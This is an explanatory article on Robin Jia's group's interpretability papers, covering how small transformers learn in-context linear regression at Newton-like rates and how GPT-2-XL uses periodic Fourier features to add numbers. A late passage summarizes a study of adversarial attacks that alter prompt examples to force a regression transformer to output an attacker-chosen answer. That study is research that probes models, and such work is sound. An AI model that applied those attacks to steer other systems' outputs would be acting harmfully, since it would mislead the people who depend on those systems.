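# Robin Jia's research on how language models add numbers and learn in context

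## The researchers, their two questions and the tools they use

Robin Jia is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC) who studies how large language models work and how to make them reliable. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers use a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the predictions are good. The model's methods for tasks such as translating a word or adding two numbers are learned during training, not written by hand, and are contained somewhere in those weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover these methods. Jia's work in this field with Vatsal Sharan, Deqing Fu and Tianyi Zhou covers two tasks small enough to analyze closely: linear regression, in which a model has to infer a linear rule from example pairs of inputs and outputs, and the addition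 of whole numbers.

Jia took his doctorate at Stanford under Percy Liang, spent a year at Facebook AI Research and now leads the Allegro Lab at USC. Sharan, an assistant professor in the same department, publishes mainly on learning theory and optimization; in 2019, with Aaron Sidford and Gregory Valiant, he studied how much memory an algorithm needs to solve linear regression. Jia and Sharan jointly advise Fu and Zhou, who are doctoral students. The work consists of four papers. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, by Fu, Chen and colleagues, compared small transformers with known optimization methods; it was posted in October 2023 and published at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, by Zhou, Fu and colleagues, was posted in June 2024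 and appeared at the same conference. *FoNE*, by Zhou, Fu and colleagues (February 2025, published at ICLR 2026), proposed a way of building periodic number patterns directly into a model's input. *Convergent Evolution*, by Fu, Zhou and colleagues (April 2026), returned to the question of where such patterns come from and when a model can use them.

Jia writes on his page that he studies the insides of models because scientific understanding of them "lags far behind our ability to engineer them". He adds that his group tries to turn what it learns into practical gains, such as better arithmetic. In the abstract of a lecture, *Auditing Memorization, Dissecting Mechanisms, and Evaluating Behavior of Large Language Models*, Jia (2025) also said that AI researchers have a responsibility to study these models rigorously because so many people now use them. The acknowledgments of both NeurIPS papers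 list an Open Philanthropy research grant to Jia and a Google award he received for research on in-context learning. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, supplied some of the computing for the regression paper.

### Two questions

In-context learning means performing a new task from examples in the prompt. For example, given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word alone, the model continues with the French. Its weights don't change. Ordinary machine learning would run a training algorithm on the examples, but here only the network itself runs, so any learning algorithm has to operate inside its layers. The question is what that algorithm is.

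When the group took up the question in 2023, the dominant hypothesis was that transformers learn in context by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly steps in the direction in which the error falls fastest. Fu and colleagues measured how quickly a transformer's answer to a regression problem approaches the best possible one, layer by layer, and compared that speed with those of known algorithms. Regression suits this comparison because mathematicians have already worked out how fast each candidate algorithm converges. But this setup is somewhat removed from practice, since the transformers are trained from scratch on lists of numbers, not text.

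The other question is whether a model that did learn from ordinary text is computing or recalling when it answers that 15 and 93 make 108. Correct answers alone cannot settle this. Zhou and colleagues further trained GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, on sums of numbers up to 260 and tested it on examples they had held back. Success on those examples is hard to explain by recall of whole examples from the extra training. But the same sums may have appeared in the model's original training text, or the model may piece answers together from remembered fragments. To investigate further, the group had to examine the model's internal workings.

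### The parts of a transformer

A transformer processes text that software has split into tokens, which are words, word fragments and numbers. In GPT-2-XL every whole number up to 520 is a single token, so the model can answer "Put together 15 and 93" by producing one token from a fixed vocabulary. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (a long list of numbers) that represents the token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2-XL.

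Each layer contains two modules. The attention module brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the MLP module (short for multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network) transforms the information at each position separately. In the addition problem, the model has to produce its answer at the last position, after the word "Answer". Only attention can carry information about the 15 and the 93 to that position, where the MLP modules can transform it.

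Neither module overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running total at a position bears the name residual stream. If $h^{(\ell)}$ stands for that total after layer $\ell$, then

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}.$$

After the last layer, the model multiplies the total by a matrix, $W^U$, to get the logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities.

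Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so the final score for 108 is the sum of separate contributions from every module in every layer. Much of the later analysis uses this fact to calculate, for example, how much the MLP module in layer 33 raised the score for 108 and how much it raised the score for 107. The regression transformers have the same general structure, with 12 layers, but no vocabulary at the end. Instead, a readout computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant, giving a single number as the prediction.

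### Reading a prediction before the last layer

Since the residual stream keeps the same length throughout, a researcher can apply $W^U$ early, to the vector after layer 10 or layer 30. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique in 2020 and called it the logit lens. In GPT-2, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the early predictions move more or less steadily toward the final answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The token C enters the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and ranks first by the last layer.

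The lens offers a rough test of whether a model recalls an answer or calculates it. If the model looked the answer up, some layer would probably map the question more or less directly to the result. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier finding of that kind, an MLP module that maps a country to its capital. A model that calculates might instead reach an approximate answer in earlier layers and the exact one in later layers. The test is only suggestive, because a lookup spread over several layers could also look gradual.

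A known weakness of the logit lens is that $W^U$ fits the vectors that leave the last layer, while vectors in the middle of the network may follow a different format. The tuned-lens paper found that the logit lens scores some tokens systematically too high and others too low until the very end of the network, and proposed training a small correction for each layer. Fu and colleagues used a similar approach for regression. They froze all the weights of a trained transformer and trained a new readout for each layer to measure how good a prediction that layer's vectors allow. This accounts for differences in format, but a separately trained readout can pick up information that the later layers never use.

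Either way, the result describes what a vector contains. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts these methods for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token at layer 10, and that information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked token.

### Waves, remainders and probes

The lens, applied to a single module in an addition problem, gives a list of 521 scores, one for each number from 0 to 520. In some of these lists, the scores rise and fall regularly as the numbers increase. Fourier analysis measures this regularity by splitting the list into waves of different periods.

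A small example shows how. Take the numbers 0 to 7 and suppose that a module gives every even number a score of +1 and every odd number a score of −1. To find out how much of a certain wave the list contains, multiply the two entry by entry and add up the products. A wave of period 2 runs +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, exactly like the scores, so all eight products are +1 and the total is 8. A wave of period 4 runs +1, 0, −1, 0, and the products cancel to zero. The same happens with every other period. A chart of the totals is flat except for one peak at period 2, which the later papers call a Fourier spike. The full calculation for a list $s(0), \dots, s(N-1)$ is

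$$F_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} s(n)\, e^{-2\pi i k n / N},$$

where the size of $F_k$ gives the strength of the wave with period $N/k$. The complex exponential combines a cosine with a sine, so that a wave counts in full wherever its peaks happen to lie.

GPT-2-XL shows something close to the toy case. When the model works on 15 + 93, the MLP module in layer 33 gives higher scores to even numbers than to odd ones, and Zhou and colleagues found that the largest component of its scores has period 2. The correct answer, 108, is also even. One sum is weak evidence that the module tracks whether the answer is even or odd, because a module that always favored even numbers would give the same result. Only sums with odd answers can distinguish these two possibilities.

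Periods matter for arithmetic because of remainders. The residue of a number $n$ modulo $T$, written $n \bmod T$, is the remainder after dividing $n$ by $T$. For example, 108 mod 10 is 8, 108 mod 5 is 3 and 108 mod 2 is 0. Numbers with the same residue are spaced $T$ apart, so scores that depend only on the residue repeat with period $T$. A repeating pattern can combine several waves. If every number ending in 8 has a high score, the list contains a wave of period 10 and shorter waves that fit into 10 a whole number of times, with periods of 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. A broad hill of high scores around 108 shows up as slow waves with long periods.

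The group applies the same calculation to embeddings. For each entry of the embedding vector, they list its values from the number 0 up to the last number with its own token. They then add the squared wave strengths over all entries to get one spectrum for the model. A spike in the spectrum means that the embeddings of numbers with the same residue have something in common on average. It doesn't show whether a particular number's residue can be determined from its embedding, so Fu and colleagues test that with linear probes.

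A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors. For residues modulo 10 it has ten possible answers, each with its own weighted sum of the vector's entries, and it picks the answer with the highest sum. The researcher then tests it on numbers it did not see in training. Raw accuracy would mislead here, because guessing already gets half of the residues right modulo 2 and only a tenth modulo 10. The group therefore reports Cohen's kappa,

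$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T},$$

which is 0 for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. An accuracy of 55% amounts to a kappa of 10% modulo 2, which is next to nothing, and of 50% modulo 10.

A successful probe shows that a single linear step can extract the residue, so the model's own next step could in principle extract it too. The probe does not show whether the model does so. According to course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, a probe can also find only properties that someone has prepared labels for, and its results may not reflect how the model does its original task.

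### Ablation and causal evidence

All of this evidence shows only a correlation between some pattern inside the model and the right answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts such evidence into three kinds, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Associational evidence comes from watching a system, and interventional evidence comes from changing it. Counterfactual evidence, the most demanding kind, concerns what one particular outcome would have been if something inside the system had been different. The paper criticizes researchers in the field for often describing associational evidence in causal language.

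The group intervenes on trained models mainly by ablation, which means removing a component or a signal, running the model again and seeing how its performance suffers. Because a module may do several things at once, Zhou and colleagues remove chosen waves rather than whole modules. They replace a module's output with the nearest vector whose logits contain none of those waves and leave the rest of the network alone. If accuracy then collapses, the model needed those waves, at least on this task. They can also check the kind of error. A model that loses the signal for the last digit should get that digit wrong but still give an answer close to the right one, and if it fails in some other way, the researchers have misunderstood what the signal does.

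Even interventions have limits. After a removal, the later layers receive vectors that may never have occurred in training, and this mismatch can cause part of the damage. Choosing the nearest possible vector reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. An intervention that works on one set of test questions may also fail on others, and the causality paper reports that this happens often. More than one explanation of the mechanism can also fit the same result.

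What researchers can learn from an experiment also depends on what they change. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu and colleagues alter the training text and train new models on it, which gives causal evidence about where a pattern comes from but much less about how a finished model uses it. In the regression paper's experiment, also called an ablation, Fu and colleagues vary the size of the transformer's internal vectors and compare the resulting models to see how large the vectors need to be for the task. To support their claim about which procedure the transformer runs, they compare its predictions with those of known algorithms and prove that a transformer can carry out one of them.

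## 2023: in-context linear regression and Newton's method

### The gradient-descent hypothesis

Two papers from 2022 shaped the view that Fu and colleagues disputed. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues constructed weights that make one attention layer perform exactly one gradient step. When they trained a small model of this kind, its weights came out close to their construction. On this view, a deeper transformer takes more steps, about one per layer. In 2023 Kwangjun Ahn and colleagues added preconditioning, in which the model rescales the problem so that the error falls at more similar rates in all directions.

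The evidence for gradient descent was best in very small models. Von Oswald's models used linear attention, which leaves out softmax, the function that standard attention uses to turn its scores into proportions. In *One Step of Gradient Descent Is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2024) proved that a single layer of linear attention can do no better on the regression task than one step of gradient descent. But a single layer has little capacity for a more sophisticated method, and the trained models of Akyürek and colleagues matched both gradient descent and exact least squares. Fu and colleagues wanted to know what happens in a deeper, more standard transformer.

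They took their task from the 2022 paper *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by Garg, Tsipras and colleagues. Each prompt has its own hidden rule, a vector $w^*$ of 20 random numbers. Each example pairs an input $x$, also 20 random numbers, with its label $y = w^* \cdot x$. The model receives up to 40 such pairs and, after each one, predicts the label of the next input. It has the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer (attention computations that run in parallel) and 9.5 million weights. They trained it from scratch only on prompts of this kind.

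Twenty examples are normally enough to determine the 20 unknown numbers. With fewer, infinitely many vectors fit, and the best guess is the shortest one. Ordinary least squares, the textbook method, gives the right answer in both cases.

### Gradient descent and Newton's method

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs seen so far, $y$ the list of their labels, and $S = X^\top X$. Least squares computes $w = S^{-1} X^\top y$, with a generalized inverse if there are too few examples. The expensive part is inverting $S$. Gradient descent avoids it by starting from $w_0 = 0$ and repeating

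$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,(S w_k - X^\top y),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This is a first-order method, because it uses only the slope of the error. Second-order methods also use the curvature, which tells them how the slope changes from place to place. Iterative Newton's method is one of these. It improves an estimate $M_k$ of the inverse and computes the weights from it:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y.$$

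In one dimension $S$ is just a number. Suppose it is 10, so that its inverse is 0.1, and start from the poor guess $M_0 = 0.01$. Then $S M_0$ is 0.1 where a correct inverse would give 1, and 0.9 of the error remains. One Newton iteration gives $M_1 = 0.02 - 10 \times 0.0001 = 0.019$, which leaves 0.81. The next gives 0.03439, which leaves 0.6561. Each iteration squares the fraction that remains, because

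$$1 - S M_{k+1} = (1 - S M_k)^2.$$

Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 multiplies the error by 0.9 at every step, so $k$ steps leave an error of $0.9^k$. From the same start, $k$ Newton iterations leave an error of $0.9^{2^k}$. Six Newton iterations therefore reduce the error to about 0.0012, the same as 64 gradient steps, and a seventh reduces it as much as another 64 steps would.

With 20 dimensions, the number of steps also depends on the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $S$. When $\kappa$ is large, the error surface is steep in some directions and almost flat in others, so no single step size suits both. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to $\kappa \log(1/\epsilon)$, while Newton's method needs only about $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$.

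### Comparing layers with iterations

The retrained readouts give one set of predictions for each of the 12 layers. Fu and colleagues compared these with each algorithm's predictions after 1, 2, 3 and more iterations, using two measures of similarity. For error similarity, they listed the transformer's errors as the examples accumulated, did the same for the algorithm, and computed the cosine of the angle between the two lists (1 means that they are proportional). The other measure compares weights. The transformer does not output a weight vector, so they gave it the same examples with many different final inputs, fitted a linear rule to its answers and compared that rule with the algorithm's. For each layer, they then found the number of iterations that gave the highest similarity (the best-matching steps).

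Error similarity matches layers 3 to 9 with roughly 2, 5, 8, 10, 14, 17 and 20 iterations of Newton's method, or about three iterations per layer. The last three layers stay close to 20 because both the transformer and Newton's method have nearly reached the least-squares answer by then. Gradient descent matches layer 6 best after about 50 steps and layer 9 after about 900. These peaks are shallow. The similarity with layer 9 only varies from 0.984 to 0.986 between 600 and 1,300 steps, so the exact counts don't mean much, but gradient descent still needs far more than one step per layer to match the transformer.

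Overall, the transformer's error similarity is 0.991 with Newton's method and 0.957 with gradient descent. Almost any competent method would score high on this measure, because all of these methods end at the same answer and, with fewer than 20 examples, make much the same large errors, which weigh heavily in the comparison. On the other measure, induced weights, gradient descent scores slightly higher than Newton's method at the last layer, 0.978 to 0.974. The argument for Newton's method therefore depends on how fast the predictions improve from layer to layer. The best-matching number of Newton iterations grows linearly with depth, while the number of gradient steps grows exponentially.

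Fu and colleagues cite lower bounds, going back to Nemirovski and Yudin in 1983, which show that methods based only on gradients cannot do much better than $\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps. Those bounds concern the hardest problems of a class, though, and training might suit a model to the particular problems it sees. Conjugate gradient, which chooses each new direction so as not to undo earlier progress, comes closer to the transformer than plain gradient descent does, but still falls behind. Layer 6 of the transformer best matches about 7 steps of conjugate gradient, layer 7 about 14, and layer 8 at least 24. BFGS, which builds up an estimate of the curvature from successive gradients, does keep up with the transformer, and the number of BFGS steps that best matches each layer grows linearly from layer 6 to layer 11.

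Fu and colleagues also tested a harder version of the task, using inputs with a condition number of 100. These inputs varied far more in half of the directions than in the other half, and the directions changed with every prompt. The trained transformer's predictions still matched Newton's method after 21 iterations, as they had on the easy data, but gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. Preconditioning doesn't easily fix this, because no fixed rescaling suits all prompts and computing a new one for each prompt seems about as hard as solving the regression. In their 2019 paper on memory, Sharan, Sidford and Valiant conjectured that first-order methods cannot avoid this kind of slowdown.

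The group also trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads its input one item at a time and has a memory of fixed size. It learned the task much less well, with an error similar to that of Newton's method after five iterations. Its predictions did not improve from layer to layer, and a readout on the first layer did as well as the whole ten-layer network. It resembled online gradient descent, which adjusts its weights to each new example in turn, more than Newton's method (similarity scores of 0.954 and 0.920). Like an online method, it also did better on recent examples than on old ones. Fu and colleagues suspect that the limited memory is responsible, since attention gives a model access to every earlier example. The LSTM result also shows that fitting readouts to a network trained on this task doesn't automatically produce steady improvement across layers.

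The fast convergence also appeared with 24 layers, with one attention head per layer, and with slightly noisy labels. When small neural networks generated the labels instead of a linear rule, the transformer again improved exponentially faster than gradient descent, but its predictions were much less similar to those of gradient descent.

### Why k + 8 layers are enough

Fu and colleagues proved that, for any $k$, there are weights with which a transformer of $k + 8$ layers computes exactly $k$ iterations of Newton's method for inverting a matrix. Three layers prepare the starting estimate, each iteration takes one layer, and the last five layers read out the prediction. An earlier construction by Angeliki Giannou and colleagues needed 13 layers per iteration.

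The construction never stores the matrix $M$ itself. At the position of example $j$, the residual stream holds $x_j$ and the product $M x_j$. To update position $t$, the attention module takes the inner product of $x_t$ with each $M x_j$, multiplies $M x_j$ by the result and adds everything up. Because the sum of all $x_j x_j^\top$ is $S$, this gives

$$\sum_j (M x_j)(M x_j)^\top x_t = M S M x_t.$$

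The module adds $-\tfrac12 MSM\,x_t$ to the $M x_t$ already there. The MLP module then doubles the total to get $(2M - MSM)\,x_t$, which is Newton's update applied to $x_t$. At the end, the readout layers multiply each $M x_j$ by its label and sum the products to get the weight vector $M X^\top y$. The prediction is the inner product of this vector with the final input.

Attention in this proof uses ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, so a single head would lose every negative inner product. A second head recovers them. (The printed proof gives both heads the same sign, which would produce absolute values; reversing the sign of one head repairs this.)

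The construction needs vectors whose size is proportional to the number of input dimensions. In the experiment on vector size, transformers with vectors of 32 or 64 entries could imitate least squares in 20 dimensions, and those with smaller vectors could not. This fits the theorem, but any method that stores 20 separate weights would probably need about as much space.

The construction in the proof differs from the trained model in several ways. In the proof, every position can attend to all the examples, while attention in the trained model is causal, so each position can attend only to what came before it. The trained model also uses softmax where the proof's iteration layers use ReLU. Fu and colleagues outline an extension to causal attention for prompts with many more examples than dimensions, but leave the error analysis to future work. A bigger problem is that twelve layers would leave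 room for only four iterations, while the trained model's predictions match about 21, so it must be doing something else. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them.

### Which algorithm is it?

Because BFGS matches the transformer too, Fu and colleagues "do not claim that Transformers specifically implement Iterative Newton", only that the models approximate some second-order method. The paper's title also became narrower. Fu's page for his *Talk at Duke NLP Seminar* lists an earlier version, in which transformers learn "higher-order optimization methods". The published title refers instead to "second-order convergence rates", which matches the experiments, since they measure speed.

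Even "second-order" may be too narrow a description of the method. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, compared trained transformers with a family of procedures that extend Newton's iteration. Each iteration of the order-$n$ version raises the remaining error to the $n$-th power, and Newton's iteration is the case $n = 2$. Three Newton iterations therefore raise the error to the eighth power, as does one iteration of order 8. A heatmap of best-matching steps looks the same whether a layer runs three Newton iterations or one eighth-order iteration.

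Giannou and colleagues also studied logistic regression, where each label takes one of two values and no formula gives the solution directly. They proved that a transformer with linear attention can run Newton's method to within error $\epsilon$ using a number of layers that grows only as $\log\log(1/\epsilon)$. However, the width required grows as $1/\epsilon^8$, so halving the error takes vectors 256 times as long. In their experiments, the trained models seemed to do better than Newton's method in the early layers. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) offers a first-order account of the same task, which extends the dispute to classification.

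In 2024, Max Vladymyrov and colleagues made the distinction between gradient descent and Newton's method less clear. They found that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Iterative Newton by approximating the matrix inverse implicitly, and that it reaches second-order convergence rates. Fu and colleagues count this in their favor, and they are right about speed. But people who think transformers learn by a form of gradient descent can cite the same result. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call the procedure, although plain gradient descent at one step per layer is ruled out for these models.

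Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence by reading the procedure out of a model's weights. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, they trained a transformer with linear attention and no MLP modules to fill in missing blocks of matrices, a task that includes regression. From the algebra of the trained layers, they extracted an explicit update rule that the model had learned without being given it, and they proved that the rule converges at a second-order rate when all the data are available at once. The finding supports Fu and colleagues on whether training can find such a method, which their theorem leaves open, but linear attention makes the algebra tractable in a way that softmax does not.

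Some transformers may not need to iterate to solve linear regression. Gradient descent and Newton's method both replace division with repeated multiplication and addition, operations that suit attention. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) shows how a very small transformer can output the least-squares answer directly for one input variable, using layer normalization, a standard rescaling step, to do the division. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), constructs a transformer with masked attention that also calculates the least-squares estimate. Both constructions solve a much simpler problem than 20-dimensional regression.

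These results all concern models trained on regression. For language models trained on text, Damai Dai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning by gradient descent, but Lingfeng Shen and colleagues argued the same year that real language models do not learn in context that way. In an Alignment Forum post, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, the writer complains that von Oswald's abstract had led them to expect an explanation of how GPT learns from a few examples, which Fu and colleagues' experiments don't provide either.

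### Tests on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

Newton's method works on regression problems from any distribution, so a transformer that has learned it should also work on problems unlike those in its training.

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested this with the same 20 dimensions and 40 examples. They trained a transformer on inputs from a 10-dimensional half of the space and then gave it inputs from the other half. Least squares handles both equally well, but the transformer's error rose sharply. The transformer's errors also did not match those of least squares run on inputs stripped of the unfamiliar directions, as they would if it ran least squares on the directions it knew and ignored the rest. On familiar prompts, the model's vectors just before the readout vary mainly along two fixed directions. A detector based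 on this pattern accepted 94% of familiar prompts but only 19% of those from the other half.

Their model also did worse than least squares on familiar inputs, by several orders of magnitude once there were more examples than dimensions. This is evidence against the model computing exact least squares. It is weaker evidence against Fu and colleagues' claim, because an approximate Newton's method that stops after about 20 iterations would also do worse than exact least squares.

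Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) focused on precision in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*. They trained transformers of up to 64 layers on problems with 5 unknowns and 20 examples. At first, added layers reduced the error faster than gradient steps do, as in Fu and colleagues' experiments. But the gains faded, and between 32 and 64 layers the squared error stayed near $10^{-8}$, about a million times worse than gradient descent achieves if it runs long enough. Fu and colleagues had seen progress slow in later layers too, and guessed that training does little to reduce an error that is already tiny. Liu and colleagues also found an obstacle in the architecture, proving that one layer of softmax attention cannot multiply numbers exactly. In another test, making the target values 10 times larger increased a 12-layer transformer's squared error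 by a factor of $10^8$, but made no real difference to gradient descent.

Not every change of distribution does this much harm. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, showed that one layer of linear attention tolerates labels that don't follow a linear rule exactly, but fails when the inputs come from a new distribution. Larger, nonlinear transformers held up better in their experiments. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that transformers collapse on a nonlinear regression task when the targets grow or the inputs spread over a wider range, and attributes this to the architecture. The overview *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that in-context learning is algorithmic but that the training distribution shapes the algorithm, which is the view that best fits the evidence.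 Fu and colleagues' result describes how their transformers solve problems like those they trained on, and may not hold for other problems.

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, searched for worst-case inputs. Their attacks change one or more examples in a prompt so that the model gives an answer the attacker chose. If two systems run the same algorithm, an attack designed for one should also work on the other. Attacks designed for a single gradient step made GPT-2-style transformers less accurate but did not produce the chosen answer. Attacks also transferred poorly between transformers and least squares, especially those designed on the transformers. The study did not include Newton's method, but that method gives the least-squares answer after enough iterations, so the agreement that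 Fu and colleagues found in the last layers probably does not hold on such prompts either.

Attacks transferred easily between small transformers of 3 or 6 layers that differed only in their random starting weights. They often failed to transfer between larger ones, which suggests that the same training can lead to different algorithms. The closed-form study of one-variable regression also suggests this, since one of its trained models apparently did not use layer normalization for the division. Anwar and colleagues caution that their test treats the models as black boxes, so two transformers that respond differently to an attack may have learned different algorithms or may run the same algorithm with different parameters.

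## 2024: how a pre-trained model adds two numbers

Before 2024, the most complete account of addition inside a transformer came from a very small one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7, and then worked out its method from the weights. The model turns each number into an angle on a circle. Addition becomes rotation: turn by the angle for 100, then by the angle for 20, and the result is the angle for 7, because 113 steps make a full turn. The model works with the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with school trigonometry,

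$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

where $w$ sets how far one step turns. It does this for five values of $w$ and scores each candidate answer $c$ by a weighted sum of the five waves $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. All five peak together at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Removing these five frequencies reduced the model to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

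Zhou and colleagues found periodic features in a language model doing ordinary addition, even though the model learned from all kinds of text, not from one narrow task. Ordinary addition also doesn't wrap around the way modular addition does, so a circle is a less obvious fit for it.

### Following 15 + 93 through the layers

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on addition questions in five phrasings, such as "Put together 15 and 93". They held back 3,420 of about 34,000 questions for the final test, and the model answered 99.74% of those correctly.

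The logit lens shows that the model reaches the answer gradually. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-ranked number is usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one, and the exact answer comes later. The scores from single modules suggest why. For 15 + 93, most MLP modules favor numbers near 108, which Zhou and colleagues call approximation. Some also favor numbers with a particular remainder, which they call classification. The MLP module in layer 33 favors even numbers, and the one in layer 45 favors numbers with the right last digit. The scores from nearly all the attention modules have repeating patterns, and the attention module in layer 40 favors numbers that share 108's remainders modulo 5 and 10. Averaged over the whole test set, both types of module show spikes at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the last 15 layers, but only the MLP modules also have strong slow waves.

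The model needs both kinds of information to determine the answer. If the slow waves place the sum somewhere from 103 to 112 and the last digit is 8, the sum must be 108. The model doesn't need a separate signal for the last digit, because an even number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 always ends in 8.

A model would have trouble distinguishing 108 from 107 using slow waves alone. A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 is only 0.007% lower at 107, so a tiny error in its position would give 107 the higher score. Faster waves that peak at 108 drop much more by 107. A wave of period 10 is 19% lower there, a wave of period 5 is 69% lower, and a wave of period 2 is at its lowest point. These fast waves are equally high at 108 and 118, but a moderately slow wave of period 104 is 18% lower at 118. In the final scores for this question, the five strongest waves alone add up to a peak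 at 108.

Zhou and colleagues tested what single waves contribute by letting every module write only one. With only the period-2 wave, the model's answers had the correct parity 99.59% of the time. This can't be explained by a preference for even numbers, since many of the test sums are odd. With only the period-520 wave, more than 96% of the answers were wrong, but they clustered around the correct sum in a bell curve.

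### Removing the slow or the fast waves

The main causal test removes many waves at once. Component $k$ of the scores has a period of $520/k$. Components below 50 count as low-frequency, and those from component 50 (period 10.4) up count as high-frequency. The wave of period 10 (component 52) is therefore just inside the high-frequency group.

Let $x$ be the output of a module. The scores it contributes are $W^U x$, a Fourier matrix $F$ turns these scores into wave strengths, and a matrix $B$ of ones and zeros selects the waves to remove. The filter then finds the vector $y$ that

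$$\text{minimizes } \lVert x-y\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad B F W^U y = 0.$$

The vectors that satisfy this condition form a subspace, so the one closest to $x$ is the orthogonal projection of $x$ onto that subspace. If the columns of $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, then $y = N N^\top x$. The same projection applies to every question, so the filter can't supply any information about the answer.

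With no filter the accuracy is 99.74%. With the filters it is as follows.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency (period above 10.4) | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| High-frequency (period 10.4 or less) | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

The model clearly depends on the MLP modules for the slow waves and on attention for the fast ones, but this division is only partial. The MLPs also carry remainder information, which matters most when the signal from attention is missing. Removing the fast waves from the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by less than two points, though it raises the loss (the training error measure, which also reflects the model's confidence) from 0.0073 to 0.1213. When attention's fast waves are already gone, removing those in the MLPs lowers accuracy by another 51 points.

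The same reasoning applies to the slow waves. Zhou and colleagues write that the MLPs alone perform the approximation, but removing the slow waves from attention as well as from the MLPs lowers accuracy from 35.89% to 5.94%, so attention must contribute something to it. Comparisons between the two rows are less informative, because the high-frequency band contains about four times as many waves as the low-frequency band.

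The mistakes are better evidence than the accuracy figures. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, always a multiple of 10, so the last digit stayed right. Without fast waves in attention, the errors were all smaller than 6: the model still knew roughly how large the sum was but got the last digit wrong. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce two such different patterns. (One sentence in the paper assigns the two roles the wrong way round, but the table and the rest of the text agree with the account given here.)

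The spikes also appeared when the questions had the form "15,93+", and in a copy of GPT-2-XL fine-tuned on multiplication, which reached 74.58% accuracy. The evidence for these variants is only a spectrum, with no filtering test, and Fu and colleagues were more cautious about what a spectrum can prove in a later paper on number representations.

### Errors in other models

Fine-tuning might have created a mechanism that ordinary language models lack, so Zhou and colleagues tested two open models, GPT-J and Phi-2, without extra training, using four worked examples in the prompt. Both had spikes at the same periods. GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases, and Phi-2's in 73%. If errors were spread evenly, about 10% would be multiples of 10.

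The researchers also tested three closed models without giving them examples in the prompt. All of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors were multiples of 10, as were 87% of PaLM-2's. They couldn't look inside these models, so their suggestion that the models use Fourier features is based only on behavior.

That inference is weak, because other methods of addition produce the same errors. A child who adds in columns and forgets to carry also gets the last digit right and is off by 10 or 100. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes evidence that some models have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when a three-digit number is a single token. A failure in the tens circuit would also produce an error that is a multiple of 10.

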